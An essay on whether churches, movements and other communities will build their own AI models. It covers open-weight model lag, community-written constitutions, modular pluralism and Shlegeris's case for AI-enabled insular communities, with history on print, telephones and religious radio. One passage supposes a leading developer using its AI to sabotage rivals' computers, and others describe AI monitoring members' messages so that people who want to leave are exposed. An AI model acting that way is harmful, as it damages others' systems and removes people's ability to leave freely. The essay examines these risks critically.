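Srinivasan's factions are mostly companies and countries. Having many models also doesn't guarantee many sets of values. Americans in the Stanford and Dartmouth study mostly saw the models as leaning the same way. For a church or a political movement, the premise holds only if the models it can obtain and modify are about as good as the best.

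Open-weight models are fairly close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag in 2026 at four months, which was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private benchmarks may give the fairer figure, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

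A lag of a few months hardly matters for a catechism class, but it matters more for a balance of power, particularly since the lag in cybersecurity is one of the longer ones. A community would also have to repeat its customisation with each new base model or fall further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives encouraging examples of groups that went further and built their own models: a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it also reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of the training data, so a church that adapts one of them can't fully check which values it has inherited.

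Some people who share Srinivasan's picture of many AIs are more cautious about it, because even in a close race a leader could use its AI to build a better one and pull away. Whether this happens depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long it takes compared with the lead. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer with a three-month lead completes at most one round before its rivals reach the point where it started. Weaker rivals can also combine against the strongest, which then has to be more powerful than all of them together. Both considerations make a world of many AIs more likely. But a leader might sabotage its rivals' computers first, and competition might erode any values that put an AI at a disadvantage, so a community with its own AI might still have to compromise the AI's principles to keep up.

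### A constitution that members write

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that tries to give the public more say over AI, has built a tool that lets any group shape a model. It grew out of an experiment with Anthropic, in which about a thousand Americans drafted principles for fine-tuning a version of Claude. Laukkonen and colleagues report that the resulting model was less biased on several social measures and did equally well on benchmarks. CIP's *Community Models* explains how the newer tool works:

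1. Members propose principles for the AI and vote on one another's proposals through pol.is, an online polling system.
2. Software sorts the members into opinion groups according to how they voted. It keeps only the principles that have high support in every group, which CIP calls group-aware consensus.
3. When a user asks a question, the model analyses it against the finished constitution and drafts an answer. It then checks the draft against the principles and revises it before the user sees anything.

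The second step is meant to stop a majority from overriding the minority. Suppose 80 members belong to one opinion group and 20 to another, and 90% of the first group and 10% of the second support a principle. It would win an ordinary vote by 74 to 26, but group-aware consensus would reject it. The third step steers the model as it answers, without retraining it, so it is closer to prompting than to fine-tuning.

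One of the groups that tried it, the Second Life Project, consists of people returning from long prison sentences. They wanted somewhere to ask questions they couldn't safely ask a therapist employed by a parole department, who might pass the conversation on. Their constitution requires the AI to always refer people to a lawyer before a parole officer. This rule is a good example of the local knowledge that Leibo and Laukkonen have in mind, and CIP doubts that a panel of outside experts would have thought of it. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and Nigerian influencers wanted one that respected the country's religious and cultural norms.

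CIP's *Community Model Library* lists 22 models. They include one for AI and Faith, a group that brings several religions into debates about AI ethics, and one for The Maintainers, a network of people interested in repair and infrastructure. Others are closer to jokes or art projects, such as models based on quotations from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch. None is listed as belonging to a single church or political party.

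All three groups finished their constitutions, but their members hardly used the models. CIP, which gives no usage figures, explains that most people use a chatbot alone, for their own tasks, and can get what they want from ChatGPT by asking for it. Members had also found it much easier to agree on a value such as fairness than to name something existing chatbots got wrong.

This is a problem for the prediction that communities will want their own chatbots, although these three groups may be a weak test of it. As far as CIP's account shows, none of them had a creed to protect or any way to discipline members who went back to ChatGPT. CIP concludes that collective control suits systems that an institution runs for many people, such as a school district's AI tutor, a hospital's triage system or a court's case-management tools. Nobody can get a different result from those systems just by writing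 a better prompt.

### Small community models that advise a large one

A different design gives each community a model but doesn't ask people to choose between them. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, took a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, and fine-tuned six copies. Each copy learned from news or Reddit posts with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning slant. When a user asks a question, the small models write comments on it, and a large general model such as ChatGPT uses them to answer. How it uses them depends on which kind of pluralism the user wants:

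- To show a range of views, the large model reads all the comments and combines them into one answer.
- To answer from a chosen viewpoint, it picks the comment that best reflects that viewpoint and bases its answer on it.
- To match a population, it works out separately how likely it would be to give each answer after reading each comment, then averages the results according to the size of each community. If three communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a country, and their comments lead the model to favour a policy with probabilities of 80%, 40% and 10%, the combined figure is 40 + 12 + 2, or 54%.

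The large model's parameters don't change, so the first two methods work with a closed commercial model. Adding a neglected community means training one more small model. When Feng and colleagues added one for African cultures, the system's answers moved 6.7% closer to survey responses from Nigeria and Kenya, without getting worse for unrelated countries. The design also made ChatGPT somewhat better at answering as a party's supporters would. It picked their most common survey answer 54% of the time, up from 48.5% with prompting alone.

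A community that supplied one of these advisers would not control the result, though. On average, only about half of the small models' comments were reflected at all in the large model's final answer, and about a third of the sentences in that answer drew on none of them. The large model can leave out a community's point without any indication that it has done so.

The gains also depend on the subject. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested the method on contested health questions, such as whether to refuse a vaccine, and found that simply instructing the model to reflect diverse values usually worked better. With that instruction, ChatGPT covered 32% of the relevant values, against 18% with the community advisers. For advisers, the researchers reused community models like those of Feng and colleagues, which had been trained on news, social media and descriptions of cultures.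 The advisers may have done worse only because their training material had little bearing on subjects like kidney donation. Even then, a community would have to supply suitable material for each subject it cared about. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) drops the advisers and trains one small model to present many perspectives by itself.

### Who speaks for a community

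These designs take a community's values from different sources. Feng and colleagues used collections of text, so people who write a lot count for more than people who only read, and nobody in the community has to approve the model that represents it. CIP asks members to vote. A church might insist on its scripture or its bishops. These three methods could easily produce Catholic AIs with three different positions on contraception.

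Many communities are divided even on smaller matters. In the Reddit forums Lin and Wei studied, support was spread widely across the comments, averaging 1.54 on a scale where 0 means everyone backs the same comment and 2 means an even split among four. Larger models tended to be better at identifying the majority's favourite, so a model can improve at representing a community's majority while still misrepresenting its minorities.

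Someone also has to decide which communities can add models to the pool. Feng and colleagues warn that a hateful fringe group might want to add its own, and advise the system's operator to exclude models built for malicious purposes. That is sensible, but it gives the operator back some of the central power that the design was meant to spread. Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define a good life, and leave the question open.

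CIP offers minorities the most developed protection, since any sizeable opinion group can block a principle it strongly dislikes, but a group can't use this veto to add a principle. If a fifth of a congregation wants the AI to speak more gently about divorce and the rest don't, the constitution will leave the subject out. The dissenters also have to vote alike for the software to identify them as a group. The principles that survive are likely to be vague ones that nobody minds, so a divided community might end up with the bland assistant that Leibo and colleagues wanted to escape.

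Leibo and colleagues offer less to the individual dissenter because they are mainly interested in peace between groups. They see rules such as trade unions' strike discipline and religious groups' attendance requirements as a source of cohesion. They also point out that a society can be stable when many of its members only act as if they agree, out of self-interest or under coercion. By that standard, a community AI could succeed even if many of its users resented it. Their safeguards are the limits set by the wider society and the existence of several authorities, so that the community is never the only authority.

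Laukkonen and colleagues rely more on choice. They distinguish guidance users have agreed to from guidance others impose on them. They also want groups to be free to "fork and exit", which means copying a set of values, changing it and leaving. An adult who dislikes one package can look for another. But in their own example, a parent buys the homeschooling package that the child has to learn from.

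## The case that communities will use AI to close themselves off

In *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000* (2025), Buck Shlegeris describes how communities could use AI to keep the rest of the world out and preserve their current beliefs for centuries. This would be a form of value lock-in within each community. Homeschooling today can't isolate children for long, because they grow up, leave home and meet people who believe other things.

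Shlegeris isn't confident that this will happen. He reaches it by assuming that several other problems don't arise. AIs don't seize power, and they broadly do what people want. Nobody uses them to make himself a dictator. Taxes on AI companies give everyone enough to live on without working. And no central authority decides how far an AI may shield its users' beliefs, so society muddles through, much as the United States does by allowing homeschooling. With those assumptions in place, his argument has five premises:

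1. Outside culture becomes more dangerous. Companies use AI to make entertainment that is much harder to put down, and new social movements develop faster. Manipulation also becomes cheap. Today it's worth a talented person's time to study the very rich and work out how to get money from them. With cheap AI labour it's worth doing to everyone, so parents who fear the outside world will be right.
2. Isolation becomes easier. AI can write a community's books, teach its children and check every message they receive, all of which now takes parents constant work.
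3. Isolation stops making people poor. Children from insular groups often lack the qualifications and contacts they need for good jobs. This matters little if nobody has to work and an AI can deal with outsiders.
4. Members live far longer. Cultures change partly because old people die. If medicine prevents that, the elders who set a church's rules in 2025 could still be in charge in 3025.
5. People give up an AI before they give up a core belief. If a superintelligent AI tells devout Christians that their faith is unfounded, they switch to one that disagrees.

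In his example, a pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect the congregation. It replies that members will grow more faithful if they use AI to defend their faith, and will lose it if they don't. It then recommends content filters, lessons that prepare children to resist doubt, and monitoring. Some of the congregation follow the advice and keep their faith for a very long time. The AI gave the pastor an honest answer and the help he asked for, so making AI better at following its users' wishes wouldn't prevent this outcome.

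### The shortage of good writers

The least obvious part of the argument is that AI could make up for these communities' shortage of talent. A teenager might prefer to watch stories that share her church's values if they were as good as the alternatives. They usually aren't, because the church has few writers and film-makers, so she watches what everyone else watches. Shlegeris thinks this shortage is an important reason societies hold together. With AI, her church could have ten thousand novels as gripping as secular bestsellers, and a tutor that teaches advanced calculus and never mentions evolution.

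However, secular studios will have the same AI, and Shlegeris expects them to use it to make their work much harder to resist. The church's novels might lose in open competition. If the church also controls what the teenager can open, its novels only have to be good enough, so the argument depends more on monitoring than on the novels.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, made the opposite assumption about cost. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, he expected AI-driven censorship and propaganda to divide the internet into a few large territories, because building the models would be too expensive for small groups. The Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin would each rule one, and chatbots built in different territories would give different answers on politics and morality. He imagined Mormons creating a "Christian Coalition"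 set of services, with its own email, social network and payment system. These services would nudge young people who talked about sex towards abstinence, but they would be buggy and run on older, smaller models.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo how this prediction had turned out, and Kokotajlo counted it as a failure. He had expected technology companies to keep favouring the left in their moderation, and conservatives to leave for their own services. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, where many left-wing users stayed, and other companies became more neutral or moved towards Donald Trump. Conservatives and liberals set up some separate networks, such as Truth Social and Bluesky, without needing AI.

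This miss stands out because much of the forecast was right. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions, including the expected rise in AI propaganda. He foresaw the technology fairly well but overestimated how much people would use it to separate from one another. He admits, though, that AI propaganda could be as common as he predicted without the public realising it.

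Fear might give people the motive to withdraw that they previously lacked. Political Research Associates' *Exodus or Transformation* (2021) reports that 34% of American homeschooling parents cited safety, drugs or bad peer pressure, while only about 16% said they wanted to give specific religious instruction, although around two-thirds of homeschooling families were Christian. If AI makes the outside world frightening, secular parents may withdraw too. Demand for separate schooling is already growing, although a separate school isolates children far less than a sealed community would. Juicy Ecumenism's *Classical Christian Education's Rapid Rise* (2026) reports more than 677,500 pupils in classical Christian schools in 2023–24, and 264 new schools since 2019.

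### How closed communities keep their members

Two religious groups have lived apart from wider society without AI. About 85% of people born into the Amish, a North American Christian group, stay, and perhaps more in recent years, according to the demographer Cory Anderson of Penn State. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* estimates that 13.3% of Israelis aged 20 to 64 who grew up Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, have left. The figure is 5.4% for Hasidic Haredim and 26.4% for Sephardi Haredim. Since these groups already keep most of their children, AI would make a difference mainly by helping them keep the rest, or by helping less disciplined groups keep as many.

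Stricter communities seem to keep more of their children. Associated Press' *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, citing a book Donald Kraybill co-wrote, reports that fewer than 6% of children leave the more traditional Amish groups, but about half leave the most progressive ones. Consistent with Shlegeris's argument, Kraybill says that strict groups tend to live in secluded places and that their rules make the outside world seem distant and intimidating.

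The Amish settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, is a problem for that explanation, because it became less isolated and kept more of its children. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) uses the settlement's directory to compare people born in 1928–37 with people born in 1958–67. The share who left fell from about 30% to 5%. Between 1973 and 1993, farmers fell from 31% to 17% of male heads of household as more men took factory and construction jobs away from home. Families with a father in a factory or lumber yard were no more likely than farming families to have had a child leave. Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people who saw both ways of life could compare them, and mostly preferred their own. That cause is a guess, but the settlement clearly didn't depend on keeping its children from seeing the outside world.

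Relatives may matter more than information in keeping people in a community. When the first-born child in a Geauga family left the church, at least one younger sibling also left in 60% of cases, compared with 15% when the first-born stayed. The younger siblings may have followed the first-born's example or reacted to the same parents. People who join a community also have trouble passing on the faith. At least 28% of young people leaving Haredi society were the children of people who had joined it, and Amish America's *Study* describes a similarly high risk for the children of Amish converts. A political movement that formed online and then acquired its own AI would not have extended families to hold it together.

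Money matters as well. Tercatin reports in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* that about 13% of Haredim born in 1957–61 left, compared with around 7.5% of the groups born over the next two decades and 12.5% of those born in 1997–2001. The figures come from Out for Change, an organisation that helps leavers. Its head of research, Adar Anisman, attributes the fall to the community's decision to close itself off, beginning in the 1970s. The Israel Democracy Institute points out that the people least likely to leave were in their twenties during a prosperous period that ended when the government cut subsidies in 2003. If prosperity explains even part of the pattern, Shlegeris is right that outside income would help communities stay apart. Many Haredi men already give up earnings to do so. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the number of students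 in Haredi religious academies grew by 83% between 2014 and 2024, while the number of Haredi men in jobs grew by 69%.

But a basic income would also make it easier to leave, which Shlegeris doesn't consider. Only 54% of former Haredim in the Out for Change study were satisfied with their finances, compared with 73% of current Haredim, and 58% of the men who had left worked in low-skilled jobs. With a basic income, people could leave before finding work, provided the money went to them and not to their parents or rabbi.

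A community can keep most of its members without isolating itself. Pew Research Center's *4 facts about religious switching within Judaism in Israel* found that 93% of Israeli Jews raised secular were still secular, compared with about six in ten of those raised in the two moderately observant groups.

### Keeping members while beliefs change

A community can keep its members for generations without locking in its values. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* records that the Amish grew from 200 church districts in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025. They survived partly by changing their rules. Factory work, now common among the Amish in Geauga County, Ohio, was once grounds for excommunication. Haredi separateness is fairly recent. Until the 1980s, most Haredim lived in mixed neighbourhoods, their schools taught secular subjects, and the men worked at about the same rate as other Israelis.

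Very long lives could slow this kind of revision. Elders who never died might have kept Amish men out of the factories. Most people who leave Haredi society do so by 25, according to Anisman, so a community with few young people might also lose fewer members. But people who lived for centuries would have far longer to change their minds. If a congregation whose members never died lost 1% of its remaining members each decade, about 37% of the original members would still belong after a thousand years.

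Closed communities can last without any such medical breakthrough. The average Amish woman has 6.1 children, so if 15% leave, about five stay. Longer lives would make it more likely that a community still holds its current beliefs in the year 3000.

### Would people choose to reflect?

Many people Shlegeris knows are more optimistic and argue that nobody would choose such an enclave after thinking it through. Given enough time and evidence, the homeschoolers would notice that young-earth creationism doesn't fit the geology, and would end up with a more nuanced faith or none. This is close to the hope behind coherent extrapolated volition.

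Shlegeris replies that his friends are generalising from themselves. They have organised their lives around following arguments wherever they lead, and they assume that everyone else would like to do the same. He thinks most people care more about a belief at the core of their identity than about a principle such as "believe what you would believe if you were better informed". If someone tells them that reflection will destroy their faith, they'll take that as a reason not to reflect.

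The evidence on former Haredim gives him some support, since few seem to have argued themselves out of religion. About two-thirds still call themselves religious or traditional-religious, and Anisman describes leaving as more a sociological phenomenon than a religious one. But if people leave for social reasons, AI shields look less useful. Yehuda Moses began to leave the Belz Hasidic community at 25, after its grand rabbi excommunicated him for criticising a plan to raise money from poor members for a new synagogue. A content filter wouldn't have kept him, because the conduct of the community's own leaders shook his faith in it.

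The Jerusalem Post reports that, in Out for Change's surveys of 663 former servicemen, most recruits from Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) backgrounds had left the community before they enlisted. This casts doubt on Haredi leaders' claim that army service makes young men secular, which would be a clear example of contact with outsiders causing people to leave. If contact with outsiders and their arguments seldom has that effect, an AI that blocks both will not stop many people from leaving.

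### Whether a separate AI is needed

Readers of Shlegeris's essay disagreed about whether AI companies would allow any of this. One thought the leading companies' written policies would prevent it, because they require models to be objective. Another replied that OpenAI's policy already permits most of it. This reader said the policy allows highly addictive entertainment that isn't obviously propaganda, and lets a leader who writes the system prompt stop members from getting information that contradicts the group's ideology. The reader also thought the spirit of the policy was to let Christian parents teach their children that the earth is 6,000 years old. That may be too confident, because OpenAI is unclear about whether customers can change the facts as well as the viewpoint. But if it's right, a community could close itself off with a prompt, without training a model.

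Another reader expected most people to escape anyway, because sooner or later, out of curiosity or by accident, they would talk to an honest chatbot that cared about their welfare and would patiently help them get out. The reply was that parents will reasonably want an AI to monitor their children's conversations with every outside chatbot, since some chatbots will try to exploit them. A monitor strict enough to block the predatory chatbots would probably block the honest one too. This reply is more convincing for children than for adults, who can buy their own chatbot.

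Governments or companies could require every AI to expose its users to other views. Shlegeris finds such a rule illiberal, and he deliberately describes a world without one. Whether that world comes about depends on who controls AI. Kokotajlo, speaking to 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which one to five companies run perhaps ten leading AIs, with a million copies of each, and those ten AIs decide almost everything. In that future, communities could isolate themselves only as far as those companies allowed.

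### Children and the right to leave

There is a good case for letting parents use AI this way. If parents don't choose the values of their child's tutor, a company or a government will. Believers also have more at stake than their critics usually acknowledge. Starrett argues in *The chief end of education* that if eternity is at stake, a child's salvation matters more than exams, employability and even physical safety. Even someone who rejects that premise can see that parents who accept it would be negligent to act otherwise.

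A separate education can also be open to people who differ. A homeschooling parent writing in Christianity Today wants children to learn to "communicate and collaborate across differences". Even people who leave strict communities are often grateful for them. Peaceful Societies summarises a survey of former Amish who went on to higher education. Many of them treasured their heritage, although they wouldn't go back.

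Other children have had a much worse time. In one account published by Homeschoolers Anonymous, a mother drew the curtains before hitting her child so that the neighbours wouldn't see. She allowed no television or computer until the child was 15, and restricted socialising because she thought peer pressure was a great evil. Accounts like this can't show how common such treatment is. But a child whose only teacher is an AI that the parents control has no human teacher who might notice it.

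The usual compromise lets a community raise its children as it likes, provided that adults can leave, but the right to leave does little for people who can't use it. Ben-Gurion University's *Leaving A Demanding Religion Can Mirror the Psychological Challenges of Migration*, which reports a survey of 781 former ultra-Orthodox Jews, compares leaving to moving to another country. One man, Moses, grew up believing that prayer alone could cure illness, and gaps in his schooling later kept him from earning a degree.

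AI monitoring could make leaving even harder. The Israel Democracy Institute estimates that 28% of those who left did so as minors. It also suggests that women may delay leaving and hide their intentions because the community treats them more harshly. An AI that checked every message would reveal those intentions. Leaders might also install it against their members' wishes. In research reported in Ynet's *Half of Haredim want to integrate into Israeli society, study finds*, about 50% of Haredim wanted to integrate, while officials and community leaders had put the figure at 11% to 19%.

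The Amish partly address this by letting young people decide in their late teens or early twenties whether to join the church. Those who decline lose some contact with their families, but the church shuns only people who join and then leave. A community's AI could similarly teach a child the tradition and then, from a fixed age, answer questions about the outside world without reporting them to anyone. The child would also need enough mathematics, science and language to live elsewhere. If the Haredi evidence is a guide, private answers wouldn't lead many people to give up their religion, but they could help someone who already wanted to leave find a job and a place to live.

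## How communities handled print, the telephone and broadcasting

Shlegeris expects communities to use AI to keep the outside world out, and Srinivasan expects rival factions to run their own AIs. Both are predicting how groups will respond to a new medium that carries ideas they dislike, a choice groups have faced many times. In terms taken from Heidi Campbell's work, a group can refuse the medium, filter it or rebuild it. People who expect separate AIs are predicting that communities will rebuild it.

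"Rebuild" can mean two things, though. A group may make its own content and send it out over other people's equipment, or it may own the equipment too. A preacher who writes a radio sermon owns content, but the station that transmits it, the network that links stations and the listener's receiver are infrastructure, and each may belong to somebody else.

### Print

Martin Luther, whose protest against the Catholic Church began the Reformation in 1517, relied on other people's presses. Christian History's *Preachers and printers* describes printing as a family business that people in most cities could enter without joining a guild. Printers could make money from Luther's works whatever they believed. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) puts sales of his works at more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. The reformers' pamphlets usually had about eight pages. They were cheap and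 easy to hide, and people who could read read them aloud to those who couldn't. Because transport was expensive and there was no copyright, printers in one town reprinted what had come out in another, which gave the reformers a distribution system for very little money. The Catholic Church also used printers, and had already paid them to produce indulgences, one of the practices Luther attacked.

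It is harder to show that presses made cities Protestant, because printers moved to large cities with many readers, which might have welcomed Luther anyway. Jared Rubin, an economist at Chapman University, tried to solve this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz, where Johann Gutenberg invented the European press in about 1450. Printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, so a nearby city was more likely to have a press by 1500 for reasons unrelated to its religion. Rubin then checked whether cities closer to Mainz were also more likely to become Protestant, which would make the press the likely reason. He allowed for other differences between cities, such as their size, whether they had a university or bishop, and their distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich.

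Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) concludes that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The working paper version estimates the effect at 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. If 20 out of 100 cities without a press had turned Protestant by 1530, the 1530 estimate implies that about 72 out of 100 similar cities with a press would have done so. Rubin suggests that the effect shrank because politics and the spread of printing to more places came to matter more.

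These are very large effects, and they depend on the assumption about Mainz. In the raw figures for all of Europe, cities with a press were slightly less likely to turn Protestant. When Rubin adjusted only for population and for whether a city governed itself, the relationship became positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Mainz also lies in the Holy Roman Empire, which was divided into many territories, so a reformer could often find a friendly prince or city council. Rubin adjusts for differences between regions, which helps, but distance from Mainz may still partly reflect these political conditions. Cologne, one of the busiest printing centres in the German lands, stayed Catholic.

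The Catholic Church responded to print mainly by filtering books. In 1515 Pope Leo X, with the Fifth Lateran Council, required printers to get church approval before publishing a book. In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books, a list of existing books that Catholics were to avoid. A revised Index followed in 1564, with rules that allowed some books once a censor had corrected them. The church could do this without owning the presses, but it needed rulers to enforce its decisions, and it couldn't enforce them in Protestant cities. It also had to keep reading new books for four centuries. The Index lost the force of church law in 1966.

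In 1529, before the Roman Index existed, Salonika's rabbinic leaders forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis and threatened offenders with a ban, according to the Jewish journal Sapir. Printing still flourished, partly because many Jews found it useful for study. Rabbi David Ganz, born in 1541, thought that without printing Israel would have forgotten the Torah.

### The telephone in Lancaster County

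Nobody can approve a telephone call in advance, the way a censor can approve a book before it goes on sale. The Amish and Mennonites of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, therefore argued much more about who should have a telephone and where than about what people could say on it.

Promoters set up fourteen telephone companies in the county between 1898 and 1912, and Mennonites sat on several of the boards (Umble, 2003, *Sinful Network or Divine Service*). One director belonged to the Old Order Mennonites, a traditional group that had left the main Mennonite church in 1893. The Old Order groups could see the telephone's practical benefits, but they expressed their faith through a way of life more than through doctrine, and that life depended on visiting, working and worshipping together at home. The telephone replaced some of those visits and connected the home to outsiders. A tract that circulated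 in the region called the telephone "a sinful network".

Some Amish families had telephones before 1910, on party lines that several farms shared. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Amish man's account of how a dispute over them began. Two women were gossiping on the line about a third, who picked up her own receiver and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and the bishops and ministers decided that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Some members refused to give theirs up, and the church lost about a fifth of its members in the resulting division.

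The telephone rule may not have been the only reason people left. The Old Order Amish keep few written records, so the story rests largely on memory. Those who left say they objected mainly to shunning, the practice of avoiding people the church has expelled. Even the man who told the story of the party line supposed there were other issues.

According to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, the church banned telephones in the home but never banned using one. Amish people borrowed neighbours' telephones in emergencies, and most districts came to permit a shared one in a small wooden booth at the end of a lane. Families write down their calls, split the bill each month and check a voicemail service from time to time. This arrangement makes calling inconvenient enough that people don't ring up just to chat, but it doesn't restrict whom they call or what they say.

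The rule about the home worked well when everyone could see the telephone wire. Mobile phones have weakened the arrangement because a member can hide one in a pocket. In some settlements, leaders have found it hard to object to the phones once most members own one.

The Old Order Mennonites in the same county compromised sooner. In August 1905 their bishop, Jonas Martin, told members not to own shares in telephone companies, but didn't order them to remove their telephones. In 1907 the eldest and most conservative deacon in the district pleaded with Martin to avoid a split. Under the ruling that followed, "they that want to telephone can go and telephone and pay for it", but the ban remained for clergy. Mennonite leaders in Ontario allowed telephones only for business, and the groups in Ohio and Indiana went through a major division. The compromise in Lancaster didn't prevent all conflict.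 Umble counts both of the county's Old Order groups among those that divided over the telephone, though both survived and are thriving.

Martin let members use the telephone network but not own part of it, and the Amish let members use a telephone but not own one at home. Both considered owning more dangerous than using, because people use what they own whenever they like and come to depend on it. Someone who wants a church to build its own AI assumes the opposite, that owning a technology makes it safer. Owning a telephone company wouldn't have helped Martin much, because its lines would have carried the same gossip.

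### Radio and the airtime rules

American evangelicals began by owning radio stations. By 1925 religious organisations held more than 10% of US station licences, according to Hoover and Wagner (1997), in *History and Policy in American Broadcast Treatment of Religion*. Ownership did not protect them for long, because stations also needed wavelengths, which a new federal commission controlled after 1927. Noell (2020), in *Broadcasting Faith*, explains that the commission treated radio like a public utility. It held that every listener had a right to varied programmes, including religious ones, so it favoured stations that offered this variety over those devoted to a single interest. *Religious Broadcasting*, an encyclopedia entry, says that the new regulations effectively closed more than half of the nation's radio ministries.

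Bob Shuler, a Methodist preacher in Los Angeles, lost his station this way. An admirer had given it to him in 1926, and he used it to attack Catholics, liberals and corrupt officials, with some success against the officials. Time's *Radio Rights* reports that the commission ordered the station off the air in a telegram sent collect, so Shuler had to pay $4.77 for it. He held a funeral for the station, with a microphone as the corpse's head.

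Preachers without their own station had to get airtime on someone else's, and two national networks, NBC and CBS, had the best airtime. In the early 1930s the two accounted for more than two-thirds of American broadcasting, according to *Coloring Sound* (2026). NBC had declared in 1928 that it would serve only the central agencies of the great faiths, not individual churches or small movements. By 1931 neither network would sell time for religion. Instead, they gave free airtime to established bodies such as the Federal Council of Churches, on the understanding that speakers would stick to broad truths and avoid controversy. Time's *Maier v. Council* called the CBS programme "innocuous".

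Christianity Today's *Don't Touch That Dial* (2008) describes this as an attempt by mainline Protestants to silence popular conservative preachers. Hoover and Wagner doubt there was much of a plot. Evangelicals wanted to preach doctrine, the networks wanted programmes that would offend nobody, and no schedule could satisfy both. The pastor who wants chatbots to mention God is in much the same position as those evangelicals.

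A few outsiders did get onto the networks by fitting in. Latter-day Saints and Black Protestants won regular Sunday slots with sacred music, which sounded less controversial than sermons. NBC classified as "music" the Southernaires, a Black quartet who performed as if from a little country church, and CBS described the Black preacher Lightfoot Solomon Michaux's services as folklore. These labels got the performers past the rules on religion. But the performers also had to sound the way white executives expected, and some middle-class Black listeners thought Michaux was clowning.

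Most evangelicals had to buy time from the smaller Mutual network or from independent stations, and ask their listeners for the money. Broadcasters who paid still had to satisfy the station's owner. In Buffalo, Herman Hahn's church was paying $49 a week for fifteen minutes when the station asked him to cut "certain unfortunate phrases" from a talk. Hahn, a socialist, refused, and the station barred him.

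In 1944 evangelicals organised to defend their right to buy airtime for religious programmes. Wheaton College's *National Religious Broadcasters Records* dates their first conference, attended by 150 broadcasters, to April, and the formal founding of National Religious Broadcasters, with 48 charter members, to September. ABC agreed to sell religious airtime in 1949, partly because of pressure from the association. In 1956 the National Council of Churches, which spoke for the mainline denominations, proposed that all airtime for religious broadcasting be given free rather than sold. The evangelicals fought the proposal for several years and won. Federal rulings in 1960 encouraged stations to sell religious airtime.

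The churches with free airtime turned out to have the weaker position because they had never needed to raise money from an audience. When cable and satellite let broadcasters reach the whole country without the networks, evangelicals already knew how to fund their own programs. Their success gave the networks an excuse to stop giving time away, and by the late 1990s free network time had almost disappeared. Being shut out had kept evangelicals on weaker stations for decades, but it had also made them independent.

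### Father Coughlin, and a company that owned its stations

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, built a national radio network without owning any infrastructure. CBS began carrying his programme in 1930. When it asked him to drop his political attacks and submit scripts in advance, he appealed to his listeners, who sent CBS 1.25 million protest letters. CBS dropped him anyway. He soon assembled his own network by buying time from individual stations and connecting them over leased telephone lines.

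Father Charles Coughlin's radio programme reached about 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s, according to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021). Coughlin at first supported President Franklin Roosevelt but had turned against him by the 1936 election, and the economist Tianyi Wang estimated how many votes Roosevelt lost as a result. Places with good reception could have differed politically from places without it, so Wang compared each county's actual signal with the signal it would have had if the land were flat. The difference depends mostly on which counties happened to have hills between them and a transmitter. One standard deviation of extra exposure, a fairly ordinary difference between counties, cut Roosevelt's share of the vote by about 2.4 percentage points. The effect was larger where there were more Catholics. Counties with better reception in 1936 had not tended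 to vote less Democratic in the elections from 1920 to 1932, which makes it more plausible that Coughlin caused the drop.

In an interview with the American Economic Association, Wang estimated that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. Most studies of news media find persuasion rates between 6% and 20%. Roosevelt still won easily. Coughlin became openly antisemitic and pro-Nazi later in the decade, and places with more exposure to him were more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

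His network depended on station owners' willingness to sell him airtime. In 1939 their trade association adopted a code that restricted controversial speakers on paid programmes and banned attacks on other races and religions. Almost no station would then sell him time, and he was off the air in 1940. Buying from dozens of stations had protected him against CBS, but it didn't help when the stations acted together.

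Salem Communications, a Christian company, bought the stations as well. It grew from 18 stations in 1994 to more than 100 in 2005, after the government had dropped its rule on balanced coverage and loosened limits on ownership. In *From the Pulpit to the Polls*, McRae (2025) applied Wang's method to this expansion. Between 1992 and 1996, one standard deviation of extra signal raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by about 0.8 points, mainly in counties with many evangelicals. McRae estimates that Salem persuaded about 3% of its listeners, far fewer than Coughlin did, although the effect lasted at least five elections. Owning the stations seems to have done more to prolong Salem's influence than to help it persuade listeners.

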